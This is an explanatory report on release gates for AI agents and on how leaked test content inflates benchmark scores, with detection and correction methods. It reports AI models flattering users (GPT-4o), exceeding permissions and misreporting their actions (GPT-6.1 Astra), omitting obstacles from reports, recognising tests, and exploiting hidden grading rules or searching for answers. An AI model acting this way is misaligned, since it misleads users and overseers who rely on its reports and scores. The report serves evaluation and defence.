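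If the judge was right and its verdicts apply to all the cases in the 38 runs, average task success would fall from 98% to about 77%, below the promotion threshold. The sample had only 40 passed cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%, and the judge makes mistakes too. Still, whether these builds deserved promotion depends heavily on the choice of grader.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

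In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had passed its checks but was too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update. Automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety tests covered mainly direct harm by malicious users, along with answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experts also spent time talking to the model. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the update, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how they used it.

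The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to check for excessive agreement and had no release test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the experts' doubts, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

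None of the three decision rules would have prevented the mistake, because each relies only on what the team measures. The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it believes this may have made the model more agreeable. It also used such ratings to judge A/B tests. If people tend to rate agreement highly, the same bias affected the training and the test.

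OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so the company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Afterwards it added tests for excessive agreement to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good.

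The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. The criticism is fair, but letting anyone with a vague unease veto an update would stop many good ones. Holding the update would have been better. OpenAI could then have asked the testers what felt wrong, written a few dozen conversations in which a user proposes something foolish, and compared the old and new models on them before deciding.

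### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was meant to handle harder tasks in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests, the model sometimes did more than it had permission to do without checking back, and did not always report its actions accurately. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original news report didn't name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

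Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or slackening when a task gets difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its permissions. The two can conflict because an agent that persists when it meets an obstacle may also persist when the obstacle is a restriction. In a weighted total, the gain in persistence might have offset the worse score for staying within permissions. OpenAI more likely required a minimum score for staying within permissions, though it has published neither the minimum nor the scores.

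Unlike in 2025, OpenAI already had tests for this kind of fault. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor, has sections on obeying restrictions and not deceiving users. Blocking the release delayed the product, and without the figures nobody outside the company can rule out that the block was a mistake.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, in late October. The company said it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to admit limitations and obstacles, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Comparing it with an older model doesn't show how GPT-6.1 Terra compares with the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed.

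*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as people intend. However, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI released them even though a similar fault was one of the reasons it kept GPT-6.1 Astra back. The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have given more weight to the benefits. Because OpenAI hasn't published its limit for this fault, outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard in both cases.

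OpenAI also found that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it changed when they refuse high-risk requests, though thezvi considers the problem only partly solved. A failed test can therefore lead to a repair instead of a cancelled release. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its scores may be weaker evidence than the same scores from GPT-6 Astra.

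### The price of a stricter limit

The shop could reduce its false passes by raising the task threshold from 160 to 164. A candidate that would resolve 76% of real requests would then pass about 3% of the time instead of 11%. But a candidate that would resolve 84% would fail about 19% of the time instead of 5%. With the same 200 tasks, the shop can't reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

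Unless a law fixes the limit, the right threshold depends on how much harm each error does and on how many candidates are bad. Suppose a quarter of the shop's candidates would resolve 76% of requests and the rest 84%. In every 100 candidates, the higher threshold prevents about two false passes and causes about 11 more false blocks, so it is worthwhile only if a false pass does more than about five times as much harm as a false block. That is doubtful if the agent only sends a few more customers to staff, but a much higher ratio would be easy to justify if it reveals home addresses.

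These sums apply only if the baseline is acceptable. Suppose the shop discovers that the agent in use gives in to five of the 60 attacks, while a repaired candidate gives in to one. Under its zero-tolerance rule, the shop would be right to reject the candidate, but customers would be left with the more dangerous agent. The shop could instead switch off the order-lookup tool and have staff answer order questions until a candidate passes. An absolute rule works best when the team has a safe fallback like this. Without one, releasing the better of two bad versions for a few days may be the least harmful choice.

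### Who may overrule the gate

Overriding a gate means releasing a candidate even though everyone accepts that it failed. People often use the same word for correcting a faulty test or grader, but after a correction the candidate still has to pass. If the team finds in the log that the grader wrongly marked a permitted 45-pound refund as a violation, it should fix the grader and rerun every affected case. If the shop has raised the refund limit and the test still uses the old one, the owner of the refund policy should approve the new test.

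Song separates setting requirements from meeting them. A business owner approves what the agent should do, and an automated optimiser may not change the criteria it has to meet. A team may retire an obsolete test after a review but may never drop a failing test just so that a build passes. These rules stop people who want a release from weakening the tests, but they don't specify who may accept a known failure.

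In Maiorano's design, the engineering team examines the builds on hold. The engineers understand the faults best, but they have the strongest reason to want the release. At the shop, they could explain the failure and propose a remedy. The decision could then go to the manager responsible for refunds and customer data, who would have to answer to customers if it went wrong.

The shop can make it easier to stop a release than to force one through. Any tester could place a candidate on hold for a day by describing a specific concern, roughly the power OpenAI's experts lacked in 2025. An override should require a named person, a written reason, an expiry date and a rollback plan. The shop could rule out overrides for the forbidden effects unless the version in use is worse.

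A narrower release can sometimes make an override unnecessary. If the candidate handles parcel questions well but issued one forbidden refund, the shop can remove the refund tool and send refund requests to staff. This changes the permissions, so the shop has to write a new release manifest and rerun the gate. The shop can also narrow the release when a provider is about to retire the old model and there is no time for a full repair.

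The shop should also track what happens after each override. If managers release nine out of ten held candidates and those agents do well with customers, the limit is probably too strict. If the agents do badly, the managers are approving them too easily. The shop can judge the agents' performance from complaints, refund records and a random sample of conversations read by people.

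## How test content reaches a candidate and turns a fail into a pass

A strict threshold gives little protection if the candidate has already seen some of the tasks and can complete them from memory.

Let p be the candidate's true success rate, c the share of tasks that have leaked, and r its success rate on the leaked tasks. Then

observed score = (1 − c) × p + c × r = p + c(r − p)

Suppose the shop's candidate would resolve 76% of real requests, but 40 of the 200 held-out tasks have leaked and it completes all 40. Its expected score is 0.76 + 0.20 × (1 − 0.76), or 80.8%, which is above the 80% threshold. A rival that would resolve 79% of real requests, with no leaked tasks, has an expected score of 79%, which is below the threshold. Because actual scores vary by chance, the worse candidate passes about 66% of the time, up from 11% without the leak, and the better one passes about 40% of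 the time.

A small leak matters most for a candidate just below the threshold. The table gives the share of tasks that must leak to lift the expected score to 80%.

| True success rate | If the candidate completes every leaked task | If it completes 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 5% | 9% |
| 76% | 17% | 29% |
| 70% | 33% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 67% |

Leaked tasks also distort comparisons between the candidate and the baseline. If both have seen the same fifth of the tasks and complete them all, a five-point regression on the rest appears as a four-point regression overall. If the tasks became public after the baseline's training ended, only the candidate benefits, and a regression can look like an improvement.

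### Sorting leaks by the safeguard they defeat

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide leaks into five types according to which safeguards fail to stop them. They ask whether the information arrives during training or during the test and, if during training, what it is about. The examples here are for the shop.

| Type | Example | Safeguard that fails | Safeguard that helps |
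|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A contractor posts held-out tasks and their answers on a public website | None, if the tasks stay private | Keeping the tasks private |
| Derivative | The team bases tasks on disputes that customers also described, with the outcome, on a public forum | Keeping the tasks private | Checking where the source material has appeared |
| Temporal | A task asks whether a parcel will be late in last winter's postal strike, and the model trained on later news about the strike | Checking the sources, which all predate the outcome | Using events still unresolved when training ended |
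| Distributional | New refund tasks follow a template that is very common in the training data | Writing new tasks after training ended | Changing names, numbers and irrelevant details |
| Acquired | The agent finds the answers in a folder during the test | Every safeguard on training data | Isolating the test and reading its log |

A private test set therefore blocks only the direct route. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has rebuilt its index so that AI developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The change is sensible, but it leaves the other four routes open.

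The types are easier to define than to apply consistently. Two coders from outside the team judged published evaluations against the scheme and some related reporting rules. They agreed poorly (median kappa 0.21), mostly because they differed on when a category applied. The scheme is more useful to the shop as a list of routes to check than as a way to label a leak.

### Pre-training text

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. That collection may include the questions and answers of published tests. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could write out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public coding test, together with their reference solutions.

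Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how much such exposure raises a score. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to the training text of small models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. They trained a separate model from scratch for each combination of model size and number of copies.

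Models trained on up to ten copies of the test scored about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy gave the test solutions a higher probability than the researchers estimate any amount of training without the test could achieve. A model can therefore have seen a test without scoring noticeably better on it.

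The high scores came from memory. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, every model's score fell back to almost zero. Raising the randomness of the models' word choice from zero to a common setting also cut scores, by a factor of up to 40 after heavy exposure but only about two after light exposure. Scores fell more on problems with long solutions, because a model reciting from memory has more chances to make a mistake. This is a problem for the shop, where the correct outcome may be as short as "refund 30 pounds" and therefore easier to recite without error.

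The dose of 100 copies can't be applied directly to commercial models. The copies made up about 2% of the training text for the largest model in the experiment and a fifth for the smallest. Commercial models train on far more text, and in the experiment, extra fresh text weakened the effect. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

### Post-training tasks

After pre-training, developers train the model further on example answers and graded tasks. This dataset is much smaller than the pre-training data, so a leaked task can make up a larger share of it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of a leak at this stage.

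With an ordinary task, it is hard to tell whether a correct answer came from ability or from a leak. Singh therefore built 2,048 tasks that can't be solved by ability. In each one, the model chooses among four values to complete a database query or a short Python program. A private registry links the task's code to the correct value, and nothing in the task itself reveals it. A model that hasn't seen the registry can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

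Singh split the tasks into two halves and trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model), one on the registry entries for each half, repeating every training record 32 times. For each task, Singh could then compare an adapter trained on the answer with a similar one that was not. The experiment covered two models and two kinds of task, with 16 answers for every version of each task.

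| Model and kind of task | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming tables or fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

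This is strong evidence that leaks cause higher scores, because each task is its own comparison and a correct answer can't come from skill. However, even a large leak turns a fail into a pass only if the candidate recalls enough of it, and the adapters recalled only a fraction of what they had seen. The largest gain closed 14% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. If the shop's 76% candidate closed the same share of its gap on 40 leaked tasks, r would be about 79% instead of 100%, and its overall score would rise by less than a point.

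The differences between the rows are harder to interpret. Singh treats them as real differences in how models and tasks respond to a leak, but Singh also scaled down the adapters' influence by a different amount in each row. The two largest gains came with the two strongest settings. Singh also trained only one pair of adapters per row, so the results don't show how much the gains would vary if someone repeated the training.

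Rewording the tasks barely reduced Singh's gains but eliminated those of Schaeffer and colleagues, probably because the models had memorised different things. The small models had learned long solutions word for word, so new wording disrupted their recall. Singh's adapters had learned a fact attached to a code that stayed the same in every version. A team that rewords a leaked task should therefore also change whatever identifies it. If the agent has learned that order 20417 goes to staff, rewriting the customer's message won't help while the order number stays the same.

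### Hidden grading rules

A leak can also expose only the grading rule. Many agent tests hide the grading program, and a model with information about what the program checks has an advantage over one with only the task.

In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker published a report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested it on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. The report has not been peer reviewed. According to Qin and colleagues' description of it, the model's output presented rules from the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of attempts. This never happened with its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the original rule.

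Qin and colleagues repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with one attempt per task. While solving the tasks, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on nine of 63 (14.3%) and K3 on one (1.6%). The researchers also wrote the start of each model's reasoning so that it would continue by listing its instructions. K3.1 Pro's lists included apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3's did on six.

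One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but the hidden test checks a range for each voice, and K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges. In another task, the model cited a prohibition that was not in its instructions and used it to choose a formula, despite its doubts about the physics. The result passed the hidden test.

An automatic judge counted these cases, and some may be good guesses, since choirs have customary ranges. The difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. If both were equally likely to state hidden rules, a split at least as uneven as nine to one in K3.1 Pro's favour would occur only about 1% of the time. The edited tasks provide stronger evidence, because a model that was guessing would have little reason to keep a rule that its instructions contradict.

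The leak probably happened after pre-training. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further on tasks from hundreds of fields, so the two models share their earlier training. This timing doesn't show that Moonshot knowingly included the hidden tests.

IT之家 also lists K3.1 Pro at 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. By the formula above, a model with a true rate of 58.2% would score 65.7% if 18% of the tasks had leaked and it passed all of those. K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules in 14.3% of tasks by one estimate and 23.3% of attempts by another, so the leak could explain most or all of its lead. It could also explain very little, because the model might have passed those tasks without knowing the rules, or failed them despite knowing the rules.

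### When the hidden test is also wrong

A grading rule missing from the instructions is unfair to a candidate that doesn't know it. For example, a good chorale could fail because one voice goes a note above a limit that the instructions don't mention.

OpenAI found leaked problems and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, and withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can cause false passes. Some of the tests also rejected correct solutions, which can cause false blocks. The two faults need different repairs, because new problems with the same kind of faulty test would still block good candidates, and corrected tests would still let a model pass from memory.

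The errors also don't cancel out, because a candidate that has learned what a faulty test checks is the most likely to pass it. Suppose the grader for the shop's 40 leaked tasks requires a phrase that the instructions never mention. The 76% candidate has learned the phrase and still scores 80.8%. A candidate with a true rate of 84% and no exposure to the tasks fails all 40, so its expected score drops to 67.2%.

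### Synthetic copies and paraphrases

Developers often use a program to generate extra practice tasks from existing ones. If the program rewords or translates a test item, filters that search for shared runs of words miss the copy, even though it keeps the answer. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which training on reworded test items raised a model with 13 billion parameters to the level of GPT-4. Angulo and colleagues class such copies as direct leaks, because keeping the original items private would have prevented them.

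The case is less clear when developers train an agent on generated tasks that only resemble the test. An agent that has practised a thousand refunds should be better at refunds, which is what the shop wants. The score is misleading only if the skill fails as soon as a request departs from the familiar pattern. This is a distributional leak, and newly written tasks won't expose it if they follow the same pattern.

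*MaxxBench*, a test published in October 2026, checks for this problem by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. One change, for example, requires lowercase filenames. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the models have become too closely fitted to the original tasks. They may be right, but the changes could also have made the tasks harder, and the similar drops fit either explanation. Testing a model known never to have practised on such tasks would help separate the two.

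### Prompt tuning against the test

Test content can also reach a candidate through its prompt, without any training. For example, the shop's team might read the failed tasks and add a line to the prompt for each fault. Angulo and colleagues define direct leaks in terms of training data, but their criterion is whether holding the tasks out would have prevented the exposure. It would have here, so this kind of prompt tuning should count as a direct leak too. Keeping the tasks off the web does not help once the people who write the prompt have read them.

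This route needs far fewer leaked tasks than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that the candidate would have completed leaked tasks at the same rate as the others, so most of the leaked tasks are ones it would have completed anyway. Developers, however, concentrate on the failures. The 76% candidate completes about 152 tasks, and repairing eight failures brings it to 160. If tasks leaked at random, 33 or 34 would have to leak to have the same effect.

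Some repairs also help customers, such as a line telling the agent to check the delivery date before it promises a refund. But a line saying that kettles from the spring sale qualify for free return postage may help only with the task that inspired it. Both raise the held-out score by the same amount, so only new tasks can tell them apart.

### Retrieval stores and memory

Many agents look up documents while they work. The shop's agent might search past support tickets for similar cases. If the team drew its held-out tasks from past requests, the original tickets and the staff's replies may still be among them. The agent can then find the right ticket and copy the outcome. A new request has no such ticket, so the agent will do worse after release than in the test.

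Checking the model's training data would not reveal this leak, because the model never trained on the task. It is an acquired leak, and Angulo and colleagues place it at the mildest of three levels, where the answer is already in the test environment. The agent should be able to read the returns policy, since applying it is part of its job. Stored information becomes a leak when it lets the agent reach the right outcome without the ability under test.

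The team can remove the tickets behind its held-out tasks, and any near-copies, from the store. It could also test the agent with a copy of the store made before those tickets arrived. Deleting the tickets only from the development set is not enough.

An agent that keeps notes between conversations can also carry answers from one run to the next. If it learns the outcome of a task in its first run, the other four runs of a pass^5 test no longer show whether it succeeds reliably. If the baseline and the candidate share a memory, the version that runs second has an advantage. Song's rule of clearing the memory between cases prevents this, as long as the team also clears it between repeated runs and removes any files the tools leave behind.

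### Search and file access during the test

An agent with access to files or the web may find the answers while it works. Programming tests often give the agent a copy of a project from just before someone fixed a bug. If the copy includes the project's later history, the agent can look up the fix. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that scores fall when the test blocks access to that history.

Web search creates the same problem on a larger scale, because a model can find tasks written after its training ended if someone posts them online before the test. According to Tom Chivers of Semafor, the answers to a cybersecurity test that Kimi K3 was taking were available on the internet. Cutting off network access is the main safeguard, but a capable agent may get around it, which is the most serious of the three levels.

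Agents may also look for information about the grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this in its August 2026 investigation of an OpenAI evaluation. Angulo and colleagues distinguish an acquired leak, which changes the information an agent has about the answer, from grader gaming, which changes how the grader treats an answer. The distinction helps a team decide whether to isolate the test, which protects the answers, or improve the grader, which makes it harder to manipulate. Learning a hidden grading rule can fall between the two, because what the grader accepts may also reveal part of the answer.

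Unlike a leak in training, an acquired leak depends on the run, so the same agent may find the answers in one run and solve the task properly in the next. The task writers therefore can't promise that every later test will be free of such leaks. The team running the gate has to check the log of each run for the files and pages the agent opened. Telling the agent in the prompt not to look for answers is a poor substitute, because it relies on the agent being tested to comply.

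The shop's agent doesn't need web access to trace a parcel or issue a refund, so the team can turn that access off during the test. An agent that will search the web after release is harder to test, since removing the search tool would change the candidate. The team could keep the tool, block pages known to contain the tasks, and invalidate any run in which the agent still finds an answer key. It should then replace that task and run both versions on the new one.

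## How leakage is detected and how scores are corrected

When an agent looks up an answer during a test, the run's log records the lookup. If the model learned the answer in training, the log may show only a correct refund. Evidence of the leak is then in the training data or the model's behaviour. A team that buys its model from a supplier, as the shop's does, can see only the behaviour.

Detection also depends on how much of the model's behaviour the tester can see. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) distinguishes two levels of access. With black-box access, which every closed chatbot allows, a tester sends text to the model and gets text back. With grey-box access, the tester also sees the probability the model gives to each token, which is a word or part of a word.

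| Method | What the team needs | Open to a team that buys its model? |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Only for data the team added itself |
| Planted markers | A marker put in the files before they leak | Yes |
| Unusually confident predictions | Token probabilities, or many short queries | Yes for the queries, sometimes for the probabilities |
| Completion of unseen items | Text output, ideally from a model that keeps writing | Partly |
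| Fresh replicas | New tasks of equal difficulty | Yes |
| Altered tasks | Small changes and a corrected answer key | Yes |
| Tasks dated after training | A reliable date for the end of training | Yes, if the supplier gives one |

### Text overlap and planted markers

A developer who holds the training data can search it for runs of words that also appear in the test. A long match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that it raised the score. For example, the training data may contain a news article that a question quotes, but not the question or its answer. According to Al-Lawati and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3 flagged over 90% of the items in some benchmarks, which does not mean that 90% of the score came from memory. The search also misses reworded and translated copies, and it becomes less accurate as training data grow to trillions of tokens.

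The shop can search what it controls, such as its prompt, the past tickets the agent can look up and any examples it used for further training, but it can't search its supplier's data.

Test authors can also plant a *canary string*, a random sequence of characters, in every test file. Developers can then remove the files by filtering their training data for the string. If a model can write out the string, it has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends strict filtering by canary strings as well as password protection. But neither filtering nor detection works if someone copies the tasks without the string, and a model might know the string from a discussion of the test without having seen any of the tasks.

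Watermarking changes the dataset itself before release so an auditor can later detect its use from a model's output, with a known error rate. Like a canary string, it can't help with tasks that have already leaked.

For a private set, the shop could adapt Singh's experiment by adding decoy tasks that nobody can solve by skill. Each decoy might ask which of four shelves a made-up returns code belongs on, with the answer recorded only in the test files. On 20 decoys, a candidate that has never seen the files should get about five right and has a 1.4% chance of getting ten or more. A set this small can miss slight exposure. Singh's adapters improved from 25% to at most 36%, and detecting a gain of that size nine times out of ten would take about 150 decoys.

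### Unusually confident predictions

Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on than to new text. The Min-K% Prob method uses only the least likely tokens in a passage. New text usually contains a few tokens that the model rates as very unlikely, so a passage without any may have been in the training data.

The method has produced mixed results. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations of modern models in which the values for seen and unseen texts were hard to tell apart, and others in which small changes in wording altered the verdict. Schaeffer and colleagues found a clear difference in probability after a single copy of a test was included in the training data, but they had trained clean models for comparison. The shop can't make that comparison because it has no clean copy of its supplier's model.

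A method based on the order of the items can detect leakage without a clean model. The tester compares the probability the model assigns to the whole test set in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to, say, 99 random orders. If the order is meaningless, a model that has never seen the file will give the published order the highest probability only once in 100 times, by chance. This sets an exact limit on the rate of false alarms. The method requires token probabilities, and it fails if the developer shuffled the items before training.

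*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) presents a method that works without them. The tester shows the model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it produces the correct next token, first on its own and then with extra context in front. Over the chosen positions, the result is

Δ = (correct tokens with the context) − (correct tokens without it)

Context, such as other items from the same test, should help the model with unfamiliar material but add little when it already knows the material. Suppose the shop checks 50 positions. If the model gets 20 right alone and 31 with context, Δ is 11, which suggests that the tasks are new to it. If it gets 44 right alone and 43 with context, Δ is −1 and the shop should investigate.

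The method measures how closely the test resembles the training data. A model trained on thousands of refund conversations from other shops could therefore appear to have seen the shop's tasks even if it had not.

### Completion of unseen test items

A more direct approach is to ask the model to write out the test. Early versions of this method gave the model the first half of a question and asked for the rest, but a good model can often guess how a question ends.

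OpenAI ran a more elaborate version on SWE-bench Verified, its set of real software bugs. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the tests and the original human fix, and could question another model for up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much specific information the questioned model revealed, another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the strongest cases. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word.

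This probe needs only black-box access, so the shop could do the same with a bought model. The main risk is that the questioner knows the answer and may hint at it. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix, but the prompt had included part of the problem description. Reassuringly, the same procedure found far fewer cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no complete fix. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorised, so the probe gives better support for retiring the test than for correcting a score.

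The continuation probe in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids the problem of hints. It uses *base models*, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to act as assistants. The probe gives each model a few solved examples and one test question, with the usual signals to stop writing turned off. After answering, some models went on to write other questions from the same test that were not in the input.

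An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. The researchers ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For a programming problem, a different program that worked just as well did not count. They tested four base models on 20 benchmarks, including these six.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
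|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

Baidu's ERNIE often continued through a test in its original order. In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the test completely, and on HumanEval it copied a spelling mistake. Chance can't plausibly explain this copying, but it doesn't show that Baidu included the tests in its training data on purpose.

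WinoGrande is an exception. Its items come in pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can write the other without having trained on it. The similar rates for all four models fit that explanation.

A rate of zero doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated, since it may have memorized items that it didn't write out. The limit on output length also varied, from 256 tokens for MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to 4,096 for GPQA-Main. Models had much less room to reproduce MMLU questions, so the rates on different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. The shop could run this probe only if its supplier offered the base model or released its weights.

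### Fresh replicas and later dates

A fresh replica is a set of newly written tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the original test. The team uses it to check whether a score holds up, whatever the model saw in training. A candidate that relied on memory should do worse on the replica. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which model families such as Mistral were up to 13% less accurate on a private replica of GSM8K.

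Any buyer can compare a model's scores on old and new tasks, but a drop could come from harder new tasks or from chance rather than leakage. If each set has 200 tasks and the model's true success rate is 80% on both, the new score will be at least seven points lower about one time in 20. To keep the difficulty similar, the same people should write both sets by the same method. The team should also test a model that can't have seen the old set, to check whether the new one is harder.

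Instead of writing a replica, a team can compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training ended. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, supports this by continually adding new problems. A sudden drop in scores after that date suggests that the model had seen the earlier tasks. The shop is well placed to use this method because it receives new requests every day and knows when each one arrived.

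The supplier's cutoff date may be less reliable, either because it covers only pre-training and later training continued for months, or because the supplier updated the model without changing its name. The requests can change too. If Christmas orders arrive just after training ends, the agent may do worse because parcels are late and customers are angry.

### Altered tasks

A small change to a known task can reveal whether a candidate reads the task or recalls an old answer. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to questions that a model should answer from a long document, by removing the document, rewording the question or changing it to contradict the original.

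GPT-4o still answered 41% of HotpotQA questions without the document. The questions are about public facts that it could have learned elsewhere, so this isn't necessarily a leak. On another dataset, rewording lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 83% to 50% but raised Phi-4's from 63% to 80%. Memory of the original can't explain a rise, so the new wording must have changed the difficulty for at least some models.

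Contradiction, which changes a question so that its old answer is wrong, gives a more specific signal of leakage. Claude 3 Haiku gave the old answer to 40% of the HotpotQA questions changed in this way. Careless reading could produce the same mistake, but testers know in advance which wrong answer to look for. For example, the shop could raise the price of a broken kettle from 45 to 55 pounds, which puts the refund above the agent's limit. If the candidate still refunds 45 pounds, that amount can only have come from the old task.

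Fang and colleagues treat an item as leaked if any one of their tests is positive. With DeepSeek-R1, this rule flagged 61% to 81% of the items in each of four datasets. The rule is prone to false alarms. If three independent tests each wrongly flagged 10% of clean items, together they would flag about 27% of them.

MaxxBench alters 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE and updates the reference solutions and grading tests to match each change. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results from four runs of each original task and two of each altered task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 15.8 points lower on the altered tasks than on the originals, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13.3 points lower, but the altered tasks could be harder, which could explain some or all of each drop.

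A model that can't have seen the originals would provide the missing comparison. If its score fell by ten points, familiarity could account for about six of the 15.8 points Kimi lost. An older model could serve, because AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026) explains that its tasks were newly commissioned, not collected from published fixes, so there was no earlier solution to memorise. But an older model might be much weaker, and one that completes only 10% of the originals can't fall by 13 points.

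Singh's design would give a better control. A researcher could train one copy of an open model on the original tasks and another on unrelated tasks, then test each copy on both versions of the tasks. Because the two copies start with the same ability, a larger drop in the exposed copy's score would be due to the exposure.

For new tests, the shop's team could check for leaks more easily by writing two versions of every task, choosing one at random to use, and locking the other away. Because the choice is random, neither set would be harder on average. If a later candidate did clearly better on the versions in use than on the locked-away ones, the likely cause would be a leak or prompt changes fitted to the tasks in use. The team would have to write twice as many tasks to use this method.

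### Marking leaked items wrong

Once a team knows which items leaked, it has to decide what to do with the score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* introduces an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every detected item wrong and keeps the total number of items the same:

corrected score = correct answers on items not detected as leaked / all items

| Base model | Original average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|
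| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The correction removes any reward for reciting the test and is easy to check, but it is very harsh because it assumes the model would have failed every leaked item without the leak.

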